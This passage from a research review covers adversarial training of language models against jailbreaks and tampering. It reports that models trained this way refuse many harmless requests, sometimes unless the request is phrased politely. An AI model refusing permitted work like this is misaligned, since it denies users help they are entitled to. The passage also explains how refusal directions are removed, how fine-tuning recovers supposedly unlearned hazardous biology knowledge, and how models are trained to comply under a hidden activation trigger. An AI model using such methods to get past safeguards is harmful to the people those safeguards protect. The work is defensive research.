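LAT may also change how a model represents refusal. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one with untargeted LAT at layer 4, and one with adversarial training on the embeddings. For each model, the study took the differences between activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and looked for the directions that accounted for most of their variance.

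The two main directions accounted for 54% and 20% in the LAT model, 49% and 5% in the original, and 44% and 5% in the embedding-trained model. Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, which would make it harder to remove, but they found it more concentrated.

They then computed a refusal vector for each model and removed that direction from its activations at every layer. The LAT model still refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original 20.4%. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. Removing the LAT model's vector reduced refusals the most in all three models, but with the same vector removed, the LAT model refused slightly more often than the other two. Its low refusal rate therefore seems to come from a more effective vector rather than a more fragile model.

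Abbas and colleagues suggest that a concentrated representation is easier to capture in a single vector. The figures fit this only loosely, because most of the added concentration is in the second direction, and one vector can't capture both. Their results also come from one older model and untargeted LAT, so they may not explain why steering works on the hardened Llama-3. They do suggest that an attacker with access to the weights should compute the refusal vector from the hardened model itself. The embedding-trained model withstood that attack best, still refusing 38.1% of harmful requests after its own refusal direction was removed.

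## Adversarial training on token embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) applies the perturbations of latent adversarial training to the token embeddings instead of the hidden layers. Embeddings give the cleanest test of what a model gains from training on unreachable states, because the reachable ones are easy to list. Each vocabulary item has one embedding regardless of the surrounding text, whereas the reachable states at a hidden layer depend on all the preceding text. No text produces the vectors between these embeddings, and finding the token nearest to a perturbed embedding takes one pass through the vocabulary.

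### How the training works

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) applied CAT to chat models to test whether robustness to perturbed embeddings carries over to real prompts. Each harmful request is paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. The adversary adds a vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token i in the request, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε, and takes ten gradient steps trying to make the harmful reply as likely as possible. The bound ε is a fraction of the average embedding length. Xhonneux and colleagues describe fractions from 0.05 to 0.1, but their list of settings gives 0.3 for two of the models.

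The model then minimises

−½ log P(c | E(x) + δ) + ½ log P(r | E(x) + δ) − log P(y | z)

The first term makes the refusal likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply unlikely. The third is a utility loss, where z is an ordinary, unperturbed request and y is a good answer to it. Without this term, the model could do well on the other two by refusing everything, especially since the refusal in the training data was always "Sorry, I can't do that." Training used seven ordinary conversations for every harmful request. The second term has no lower limit and tended to dominate, so Xhonneux and colleagues nearly switched it off once it passed a threshold.

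They also tested a version called CAPO, which needs no ordinary conversations because it ties the model to its original self. Let P₀ be the probabilities that the original model gives without an attack, and let

h = log [P(c | E(x) + δ) / P₀(c | x)] − log [P(r | E(x) + δ) / P₀(r | x)]

CAPO minimises (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, which means that the trained model under attack should favour the refusal over the harmful reply e² ≈ 7.4 times as strongly as the original model does without an attack. Raising h above 2 increases the loss, which weakens the incentive to refuse everything.

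### Robustness to real prompts

The table gives attack success rates before and after CAT, each based on 40 harmful requests. AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the many-shot attack uses 64 examples. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Many-shot | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
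| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 42% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 85% → 0% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 97.5% → 0% | 100% → 99% |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

Training against embeddings that don't belong to any token made the models much harder to attack with real tokens. But PAIR remained the most effective attack, and it worked as often as before on Phi-3-mini and almost as often on Mistral-7B.

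The improvement came from the perturbations, not just the extra safety training. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO without perturbations, GCG's success rate rose or fell by only 2.5 points, or one request in 40. The perturbations did not have to be close to the worst case. CAPO still cut GCG's success rate on Gemma-2B by 62.5 points when it used one gradient step instead of ten. However, an embedding attack with no bound on δ defeated every model.

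CAT also takes far less compute than R2D2, which trains on GCG prompts. R2D2 needed about 166 million passes through the model, and CAPO needed 553,000. CAT needed 234,000, roughly 700 times fewer than R2D2.

Attacks succeed less often partly because the models refuse more requests. After CAT, Phi-3-mini refused about a third of the harmless requests in the table, which copy the phrasing of the harmful ones in the training data, as in "Tell me a story". Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and the R2D2 model sometimes refused a command, whether harmful or harmless, but complied when the same request began with "Could you please". The Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU exam questions, and the R2D2 model refused 308.

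### Adding real paraphrases to the training

Dékány and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, combined perturbed embeddings with real adversarial prompts. They used a language model to rewrite harmful requests with 40 persuasion strategies, then searched for a worst-case perturbation around the embeddings of the rewritten request. The adversary's choices are

{E(x′) + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}

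so each perturbation starts from a prompt that is already adversarial. By default, they did this for half of the training batches and perturbed the plain requests in the other half. A simpler variant alternates between unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed plain requests.

The table compares these methods on Zephyr-7B. "Any attack" is the share of 40 requests for which at least one of seven kinds of attack worked. The last column uses a different set of 250 harmless requests, chosen to expose excessive refusal.

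| Training | PAIR | GCG | Human-written jailbreaks | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Perturbed plain requests (CAT) | 25.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 75.0% | 45.6% |
| Paraphrases | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| CAT and paraphrases, alternating | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Perturbed paraphrases, half of batches | 0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
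| Perturbed paraphrases, all batches | 0% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% | 93.6% |

CAT did well against GCG but often failed against paraphrases, which succeeded 47.5% of the time. Training on paraphrases had the opposite pattern. An attacker who could try every attack got past either defence about three times in four. Using perturbed paraphrases in just a tenth of the batches cut this success rate from 75% to 22.5%.

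Comparing the third and last rows isolates the effect of the unreachable states. Both models trained on the same kind of paraphrase, but only the last row's model trained with perturbations around the paraphrases. The perturbations lowered the success rate of GCG from 55% to 2.5% and of human-written jailbreaks from 57.5% to 10%, with almost no increase in refusals of harmless requests. This is stronger evidence for the value of unreachable states than the results for CAT alone, because excessive refusal can't explain the gain.

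The exact figures vary between runs. Dékány and colleagues used PAIR three times to attack the Zephyr CAT model that Xhonneux and colleagues had released, and it succeeded 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of the time. The 10% success rate that Xhonneux and colleagues reported for PAIR could therefore easily have been much higher. Refusal rates also vary, and three runs of the default mixed training produced models that answered between 62.8% and 88.4% of the harmless requests.

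The advantage of mixed training held in larger models. In Qwen2.5-32B, at least one attack worked on 82.5% of harmful requests after CAT and 7.5% after mixed training, though both versions answered fewer than half of the harmless requests. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 82.5% and 25%. For the version of Llama-3-8B that Sheshadri and colleagues trained with LAT, the figure was 40%, but Dékány and colleagues could not reproduce this robustness when they ran LAT themselves.

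Mixed training depends on updating the attacks as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues computed all the attacks in advance on the original model, the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% in Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 52.5% in Llama-3-8B. Including GCG prompts in a tenth of the training made Zephyr-7B even more robust, but raised the estimated cost of a run from about $11 to $80.

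*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) kept the embedding attacks but changed how training combines the losses. It essentially replaces the average loss with τ log(mean of exp(L/τ)), where L is an example's loss, so each example is weighted in proportion to exp(L/τ). With τ = 1, an example whose loss is 2 higher counts about 7.4 times as much. On Mistral-7B, adding this to CAT reduced the average success rate over four kinds of attack from 10.0% to 5.6%, and adding it to CAPO reduced the rate from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version brought the average to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of simple harmless requests.

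### Does the ball contain another token?

The simplest explanation for these results would be that the ball of radius ε around one token's embedding contains the embeddings of other tokens, so training on the ball also covers prompts that use those tokens. Two embeddings of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so the second lies inside the ball around the first only if c is at least 1 − ε²/2. This threshold is 0.995 for ε = 0.1 and 0.955 for ε = 0.3.

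Real tokens are much further apart. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the embeddings of eight language models and found that over 94% of token pairs had a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1, which at equal lengths puts them 1.3 to 1.5 embedding lengths apart. The average cosine between a token and its nearest neighbour ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across the models, or a distance of 1.0 to 1.24. A ball with ε = 0.1 extends at most a tenth of the way to a typical nearest neighbour, and one with ε = 0.3 less than a third. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) likewise concluded from three models that most of the embedding space is not near any token.

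Averages can hide near-duplicates, such as two spellings of one word. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks the whole vocabulary of BERT-tiny, a very small model. Measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, the median token was 0.106 from its nearest neighbour, and the closest pair was 0.030 apart. If the models of Jia and colleagues had a similar spread, their closest pairs would be about 0.3 embedding lengths apart, so a few tokens might have a neighbour inside a ball with ε = 0.3. Embeddings also differ in length, and two short ones can be close together whatever their directions. But replacing a word with a near-duplicate is hardly an attack.

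GCG and PAIR prompts also fall outside the region CAT covers because GCG adds tokens and PAIR rewrites the entire request, while CAT keeps the request's tokens and shifts each token's embedding slightly. For a typical request, the only real prompt inside that region is the request itself.

One possible explanation is that embedding attacks and adversarial prompts have similar effects deeper in the network. A small δ can turn a refusal into compliance, so the later layers must amplify it. Yu and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction. If embedding attacks do the same, CAT trains the later layers to withstand a change that prompts also cause. Containment could then hold approximately at a hidden layer even though it fails at the embeddings. Dékány and colleagues report some related evidence. They compared attacks by cosine similarity and found that perturbed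 paraphrases were the least like the original request and were closer overall to GCG prompts.

Another possibility is that CAT makes the model respond more smoothly to its input in general. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, connect this kind of smoothness to changes in the weights. Changing the embedding matrix W by D changes the embedding of a token x from Wx to (W + D)x. When W has full rank, an input change d with Wd = Dx has the same effect. They argue that a model whose abilities survive larger random weight changes is also less vulnerable to input changes. However, smoothness near a request is a weak guarantee for prompts whose embeddings lie ten times further away, so it can't be the full explanation without further assumptions.

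### A theory based on linear regression

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) proves a result about transfer in a much simpler model, a linear transformer, whose attention has no softmax. Each prompt contains N solved examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query x, and the model has to predict y for the query. Within each prompt, y = w·x for some hidden vector w. An embedding matrix W turns each xᵢ into Wxᵢ. During training, the adversary adds a vector of length up to ε to every Wxᵢ. At test time, it instead changes the last M inputs xᵢ themselves, each by a distance of up to ρ, to imitate an adversarial suffix.

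Let σᵢ be the singular values of the trained W, which measure how much it stretches its input along different directions, and let σ_min be the smallest. Fu and Wang prove that the expected squared error under the test attack is at most of the order of

(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. A larger ε in training lowers this bound, and Fu and Wang conclude that this explains why CAT protects against real prompts.

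The theorem applies to regression with linear transformers trained on a simplified loss that is never smaller than the real one, and it requires that embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. An upper bound can fall without the error falling, and this one barely changes when ε is small. If every singular value is 1, raising ε from 0 to 0.1 lowers the fraction by 0.01%, while raising ε to 1 halves the fraction. Real embedding matrices have different singular values, and training with another ε may change them, so this example shows only how the formula behaves.

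A more basic limitation is that the theory treats inputs as vectors of real numbers, which an attacker can change by any small amount, rather than as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Changing an input by a distance ρ moves its embedding by at most σ_max·ρ, where σ_max is the largest singular value of the embedding matrix. If σ_max·ρ is no more than ε, the training perturbations include every attack in the test, which explains why robustness transfers to small attacks. If the smallest singular value, σ_min, is above zero, some input also produces each perturbed embedding. The theory therefore leaves out the gaps between tokens, which make the success of CAT hard to explain.

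The bound is lowest when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a regulariser to CAT that penalises the spread of the singular values, β Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)², where σ̄ is their mean. They tested it on six models against six attacks, with ε = 0.05. The table gives results for two of the attacks, and each cell lists the original model, CAT, and CAT with the regulariser. The win rate is the share of answers to ordinary questions that a judge model rated above those of an older OpenAI model.

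| Model | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
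| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

CAT again reduced the success rate of both attacks on every model, but it made ordinary answers much worse. The evidence for the regulariser is weaker. Across the 36 combinations of model and attack, it lowered the attack success rate in 18, raised it in 13 and left it unchanged in 5. It made Llama-2 clearly more robust with little loss of usefulness, but it made Vicuna more useful and less robust.

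The comparison is also confounded because Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in plain CAT but only 0.1 when they used the regulariser. The lower weight on safety could by itself explain Vicuna's better answers and weaker defences. Changing β between 0.2 and 1.0 in two of the models had no consistent effect, which also makes it doubtful that the regulariser caused the differences.

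### Why defences transfer when attacks do not

Adversarial embeddings usually stop working when an attacker rounds them to real tokens. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the rounding error, which is typically larger than the change that such an attack can tolerate. The perturbations in CAT are small enough that a perturbed embedding is normally still closest to its original token, so rounding restores the plain request, which the model already refuses if its safety training covers it.

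Training against embedding attacks protects a model from adversarial prompts, even though the attacks themselves rarely transfer to prompts. An attack is a single point in embedding space, and rounding it to the nearest tokens can destroy it. Training changes weights that the model uses on every input, so the protection can extend to prompts.

For example, the two-input classifier from the image research outputs the sign of x + 10y and should label (1, 0) positive. Suppose that y can only be a multiple of 0.5 in real inputs, as if those values were the tokens. An attack that moves the input to the unreachable point (1, −0.2) makes x + 10y equal −1, so the classifier gets the sign wrong. The attack does not transfer to real inputs, because rounding that point to the nearest one returns (1, 0), which the classifier labels correctly.

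Training on (1, −0.2) shrinks the weight on y. If the weight falls from 10 to 1, the output on (1, −0.5) rises from −4 to 0.5, so the classifier becomes correct there too. The defence therefore transfers to a real input well outside the range of the training perturbations.

The weight is not guaranteed to fall that far. Any positive weight below 5 makes the classifier correct for every y between −0.2 and 0.2, but with a weight of 4 it still gets (1, −0.5) wrong. CAT may have left Mistral-7B open to PAIR in a similar way, by correcting the model's response near the training requests but not enough for more distant prompts. Adding the real attack (1, −0.5) to the classifier's training data would force the weight below 2. The paraphrases in mixed training plausibly have a similar effect, since they require the model to behave well on real prompts far from the original request.

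## Predicting prompt attacks from attacks on activations

Training a model against perturbed embeddings or activations often makes prompt attacks less successful. Such perturbations might also be useful for testing, since a developer whose first thousand attack prompts failed still knows little about whether the next one will work. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) borrows an idea from structural engineering, where a building has to withstand several times the load it will carry. The paper attacks a model's activations and weights, which an ordinary user can't do, to learn about prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet.

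Activation attacks could help predict prompt attacks in three ways. They could rank models, if the models most vulnerable to activation attacks are also the most vulnerable to prompt attacks. They could bound the worst case, if prompt attacks never do more damage than activation attacks. Or they could reveal specific failures, if some prompt can elicit the same harmful answers as an activation attack. Ranking needs only a correlation across models, but a bound has to hold for every model, and a claim about specific failures has to hold for individual requests within one model.

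### Eleven attacks on models trained to forget

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight checkpoints from each training run and added one published model, for a total of 65 models. They used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test, to measure how much of this knowledge remained in each model. The original model scores 70% on the test, and guessing gives 25%. An attack's success is the number of percentage points it adds to a model's score.

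Their five prompt attacks were GCG, PAIR, two other automated searches for adversarial strings, and a handwritten prompt that presents the questions as part of a verified answer key. The other six attacks changed activations or weights:

- perturbing the embeddings of the sentence that introduces the questions;
- perturbing that sentence's activations at layer 5;
- deleting the 15% of weights that matter least (pruning);
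- fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text;
- fine-tuning on biology papers with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights;
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers.

Each attack had to use the same string, perturbation or weight change for every question, so it could not simply force the right letter for one of them.

The first four attacks on this list predicted prompt attacks well. The more knowledge they recovered from a model, the more the best prompt attack generally recovered. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models that had lost the biology knowledge but kept their other abilities.

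They then used principal component analysis, which finds a few combined scores that reproduce most of the variation in a larger set. Three components explained 89% of the variation across the 11 attacks, and Che and colleagues suggest that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. Their correlation matrix supports this less clearly. The prompt attacks correlated with each other at 0.78 to 0.97, but the activation and weight attacks generally correlated more weakly, both with prompt attacks and among themselves. With three components, one could represent prompt attacks and another fine-tuning attacks, so the 89% does not show that the two groups have much in common.

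The correlations were weaker for a proprietary prompt attack that team members from the UK AI Security Institute ran without sharing its details with the others. Pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which both change the weights, still predicted the attack's success, but perturbations of embeddings and activations no longer stood out as predictors. Predictions were also weak for a different test of biology knowledge, except those from pruning and Wikipedia fine-tuning.

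Che and colleagues also tested whether activation and weight attacks add information beyond what prompt attacks provide. They predicted the success of the best prompt attack from the results of a few other attacks, each time holding out all the models trained with one unlearning method. With four predictors, allowing activation and weight attacks improved the fit from 0.77 to 0.83. They compared the best combination of prompt attacks with the best combination of any attacks, so some of this gain may come from having more combinations to choose from.

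They point out that the five best sets of three attacks all included an activation or weight attack. But five sets picked at random would all include one about 62% of the time, because there were six prompt attacks and six activation or weight attacks, counting the institute's, and 200 of the 220 possible sets include at least one of the latter. The extra attacks gave no consistent benefit for predicting prompt attacks on average rather than the worst one.

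### Fine-tuning as a bound

Fine-tuning on biology papers was not among the best predictors, but it usually did more damage than any prompt attack. For each model, Che and colleagues took the stronger of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks. It matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models, and the institute's attack on 60.

The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the best checkpoint from each method.

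| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best weight or activation attack | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
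| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 7.8 |

Most of the knowledge was evidently still in the weights. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 points. Che and colleagues say all their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, but the settings they list include runs of up to 50. TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning, largely resisted the attacks, but the resulting model could barely hold a conversation.

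The bound is also loose. After representation rerouting, the best prompt attack raised the score to only 28%, while the best weight or activation attack raised it to 66%. The bound doesn't rank the methods either. Across all eight, the rank correlation between the scores under the two kinds of attack is −0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points. In these experiments, the attacks that predicted the results of prompt attacks were mostly different from the ones that bounded them.

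Latent adversarial training (LAT) brought no visible benefit here. Under the best weight or activation attack, the model trained with RMU, which disrupts activations on hazardous text, scored 57%, while the model trained with RMU and LAT scored 64%. The LAT model had also lost less knowledge before the attacks, so the attacks recovered almost the same amount from both models, 31 and 32 points. Prompt attacks recovered 8 points without LAT and 7 with it. These figures come from only one checkpoint per method, but *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) tested 12 unlearning methods on the same Llama model and also found no consistent gain from adding LAT to RMU, whether the attack was a prompt, relearning the forgotten material or fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

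In that comparison, resistance to adversarial prompts tracked resistance to relearning more closely than resistance to unrelated fine-tuning, but Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning on unrelated text was the better predictor. The two studies used different training data and numbers of steps, so how well a fine-tuning attack predicts prompt attacks may depend heavily on its settings.

### Bounds for models that refuse

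Che and colleagues repeated their tests on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of which refuse harmful requests while the ninth complies with everything. They found no reliable correlation between activation or weight attacks and the best prompt attack. With only nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, so they could easily have missed a real one. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but this is less impressive than it looks because nine models allow at most eight components.

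Fine-tuning did at least as much damage as the best single-prompt attack on every model except the one that already complied. However, it generally did not match Cascade, a proprietary multi-turn attack by Haize Labs, although the success of activation and weight attacks correlated well with Cascade's. The upper bound that fine-tuning gave for single prompts therefore failed for a stronger attack, where developers would most want it to hold.

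A more powerful attack gives a safer bound but may no longer distinguish between models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine weight and embedding attacks on 21 open-weight models, tuning each attack to each model. It scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 and excluded attacks that damaged general ability too much. Every model's worst-case score was above 0.74, and all the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special defence scored between 0.86 and 0.90. These included Llama and Mistral models whose developers had trained them very differently. Larger models were no safer in a smaller test, where one fine-tuning attack raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score to 0.93.

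Fine-tuning caused most of this damage. The embedding attack was comparatively mild on the 7-to-8-billion-parameter models, but *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that unrestricted embedding attacks "essentially always succeed" against every defence it compares. The successful attacks hardly changed the length or direction of the embeddings, so an ordinary limit on the size of the perturbation might not weaken them much. To get results that differed between defences, the researchers let the attacker change only some coordinates of each embedding, such as 112 of the 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. The success rate then depends largely on the share of coordinates chosen, which isn't based on what a prompt can do.

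### Plain prompting as a predictor

In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) looked for a substitute for prompt attacks that needs less compute. They ran six prompt attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, on 33 models with 300 harmful requests. The attacks produced 727 candidate prompts for each request, and they counted the request as broken if any candidate worked. The process took about 29 minutes per request on one H100 GPU.

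They then tried to predict the results with three quicker tests. An embedding attack took about 5 seconds per request. Prefilling took about a second, and so did direct prompting, which asks the harmful question with no attack.

Of the three tests, direct prompting best predicted how models ranked under the full set of attacks. Across model families, its Spearman rank correlation with the full set was 0.94, compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. The Kendall correlations were 0.83, 0.61 and 0.73, in the same order. Ignoring ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.83 means that direct prompting put about 91% of pairs of models in the right order. It also ranked versions of Llama-3-8B at least as well as the other tests did, and it best predicted how robustness changed during one kind of safety training.

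Embedding attacks predicted the actual success rate better, with a linear correlation of up to 0.87, and ranked models better when Beyer and colleagues used fewer than 50 requests. Most models comply with fewer than 5% of plain harmful requests, so a small sample often contains no failures. If a model complies 2% of the time, a sample of 20 requests will contain no failures two times in three, while a sample of 300 will almost always contain some. Beyer and colleagues expect direct prompting to need more requests as models become more robust.

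### A shared factor behind the correlations

If a test that involves no attack predicts the success of prompt attacks this well, then the fact that embedding attacks also predict it is weak evidence that they exploit the same weaknesses as prompts. Models differ in how much safety training they have had, and more of it probably makes every kind of attack less successful. Suppose the success rates of two attacks each have a correlation of −0.9 with the amount of safety training, and are otherwise unrelated. They will then have a correlation of (−0.9) × (−0.9) = 0.81 with each other, even if the attacks work in different ways.

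One way to check for such a factor is to ask how much of a correlation remains once a third quantity is held constant. Write E for embedding attacks, P for prompt attacks and D for direct prompting. The partial correlation is

r(E,P given D) = [r(E,P) − r(E,D)·r(P,D)] / √[(1 − r(E,D)²)(1 − r(P,D)²)]

The usefulness of embedding attacks for ranking depends on their correlation with direct prompting as well as with prompt attacks. Beyer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between prompt attacks and direct prompting, r(P,D). If the correlation between embedding attacks and prompt attacks, r(E,P), were 0.90 and embedding attacks correlated with direct prompting at 0.96, the partial correlation between embedding and prompt attacks, controlling for direct prompting, would be about zero. The embedding attack would then add almost nothing to the ranking. If embedding attacks instead correlated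 with direct prompting at 0.86, the partial correlation would be 0.53.

In the unlearning experiments, the attacks' success rates also correlate simply because some models have more left to recover than others. An early checkpoint that still scores 60% has only about 10 points left to recover, whatever the attack, while a later one at 25% has about 45, so attacks will tend to recover more from the later one. Giving more weight to models that had forgotten more reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The 65 models are also far from independent, since most come in groups of eight, each from a single training run, and Che and colleagues decline to treat their p-values as formal tests.

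A stronger test would deliberately change a model's vulnerability to activation attacks and see whether its vulnerability to prompts changes too. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*. They trained copies of three small chat models to refuse harmful requests normally, but to comply whenever someone added a fixed vector at one middle layer. The vector was only 6% as long as a typical activation. They then attacked the same layer with a separate worst-case search that did not use the vector's direction. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests that the original model answered, followed by the share that its retrained copy answered.

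| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
| Worst-case perturbation | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |

On the Llama model, they also ran GCG on 25 requests, and it succeeded on 16% against the original and 52% against the copy. In the runs that got the model to begin an agreeable reply, the search took a median of 166 steps for the original and 21 for the copy. The copy looked slightly safer under direct prompting, so the general tendency to refuse can't explain why it was weaker against both kinds of attack.

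This is the best evidence that activation attacks and optimised prompts can exploit the same weakness, but it comes from one architecture and a small sample. The retraining also taught the copy to produce harmful replies, which may have made them easier to elicit with any thorough search. Ready-made jailbreak prompts showed no clear pattern. Compared with the original models, they worked better on the Llama copy and worse on the Gemma copy.

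Jiang and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such models, and none of the four released safety-trained models they tested showed a large weakness of this kind. Direct prompting may therefore work well for assessing ordinary models but miss weaknesses in a model trained, on purpose or by accident, to refuse only on the surface.

Studying a single model avoids the problem that safety training differs between models. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) examines how a model's resistance to jailbreaks varies with its operational state, described in terms of traits. A probe trained to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones by their activations reached an AUROC of about 0.97. The average position of a state's activations along the probe's direction tracked how often jailbreaks worked in that state, although the probe was not trained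 on those rates. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that successful jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction, but it does not test whether pushing activations along the probe's direction would predict which prompts work.

### From success rates to specific failures

A test can estimate a model's overall failure rate accurately and still reveal little about which prompts will work. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each, from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They trained two chat models from each base model and measured how often each of the 150 chat models complied with each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

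Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and to 0.779 for models trained on different data. Repeating a run with the same random seed raised it only to 0.844, so the pattern of failures across prompts is specific to the individual run. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for 67% of pairs that shared a run, but for 27% of pairs that shared only the data. The dataset did account for about half of the variation in how often a model failed overall.

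All 65 models in the unlearning experiments and all nine refusal models descend from a single pretraining run. Their shared weaknesses may make attacks look more predictable than they would be across unrelated models. Beyer and colleagues covered several model families, so their rankings are more general, but rankings don't identify which requests fail.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested soft prompts, which are freely optimised embeddings placed before a request, on eight language models. Soft prompts that worked on one model seemingly failed on others with embeddings of the same size, whereas earlier research had found that adversarial text often transfers between models. Soft prompts may fail to transfer because they exploit quirks that text doesn't. They could also fail when both models share the weakness they exploit, because two models can use the same coordinate for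 unrelated things.

Activation attacks can also find failures that are hard to reach with prompts. For example, the LAT-trained Llama model complied under steering but resisted a prompt attack. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows that a model can become more vulnerable to both kinds of attack at once, but not that GCG succeeded on the same requests as the activation attack, or for the same reasons.

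Researchers could test the claim about specific failures directly within one model. They would find the smallest perturbation that makes the model comply with each harmful request, then run a long prompt search on the same requests. If activation attacks reveal failures that prompts can also cause, the search should succeed first on the requests that needed the smallest perturbations, even among requests that the model refuses equally firmly when asked directly. Che and colleagues could not make this comparison because each of their attacks had to work on every question at once.

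## Activation drift under fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, whether by the developer or a customer, changes the activation that a given prompt produces, sometimes to one that no prompt could produce before. Robustness to activation edits could therefore protect a model against later fine-tuning, even if it didn't protect against prompts, as long as the edits resemble the changes that fine-tuning causes.

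### A weight change as a perturbation

Take one weight matrix W, which turns an activation h into Wh. If fine-tuning changes the matrix to W + ΔW, the same activation gives

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔW·h

The new output is the old one plus a perturbation, ΔW·h. Unlike a steering vector, this perturbation depends on h.

Suppose a toy model has only three prompts, and W leaves its input unchanged. Fine-tuning adds a tenth of the first coordinate to the second, so the rows of ΔW are (0, 0) and (0.1, 0).

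| Activation h | Perturbation ΔW·h | New output |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (0, 0.3) | (3, 1.3) |
| (3.2, −2) | (0, 0.32) | (3.2, −1.68) |
| (2.9, 0.5) | (0, 0.29) | (2.9, 0.79) |

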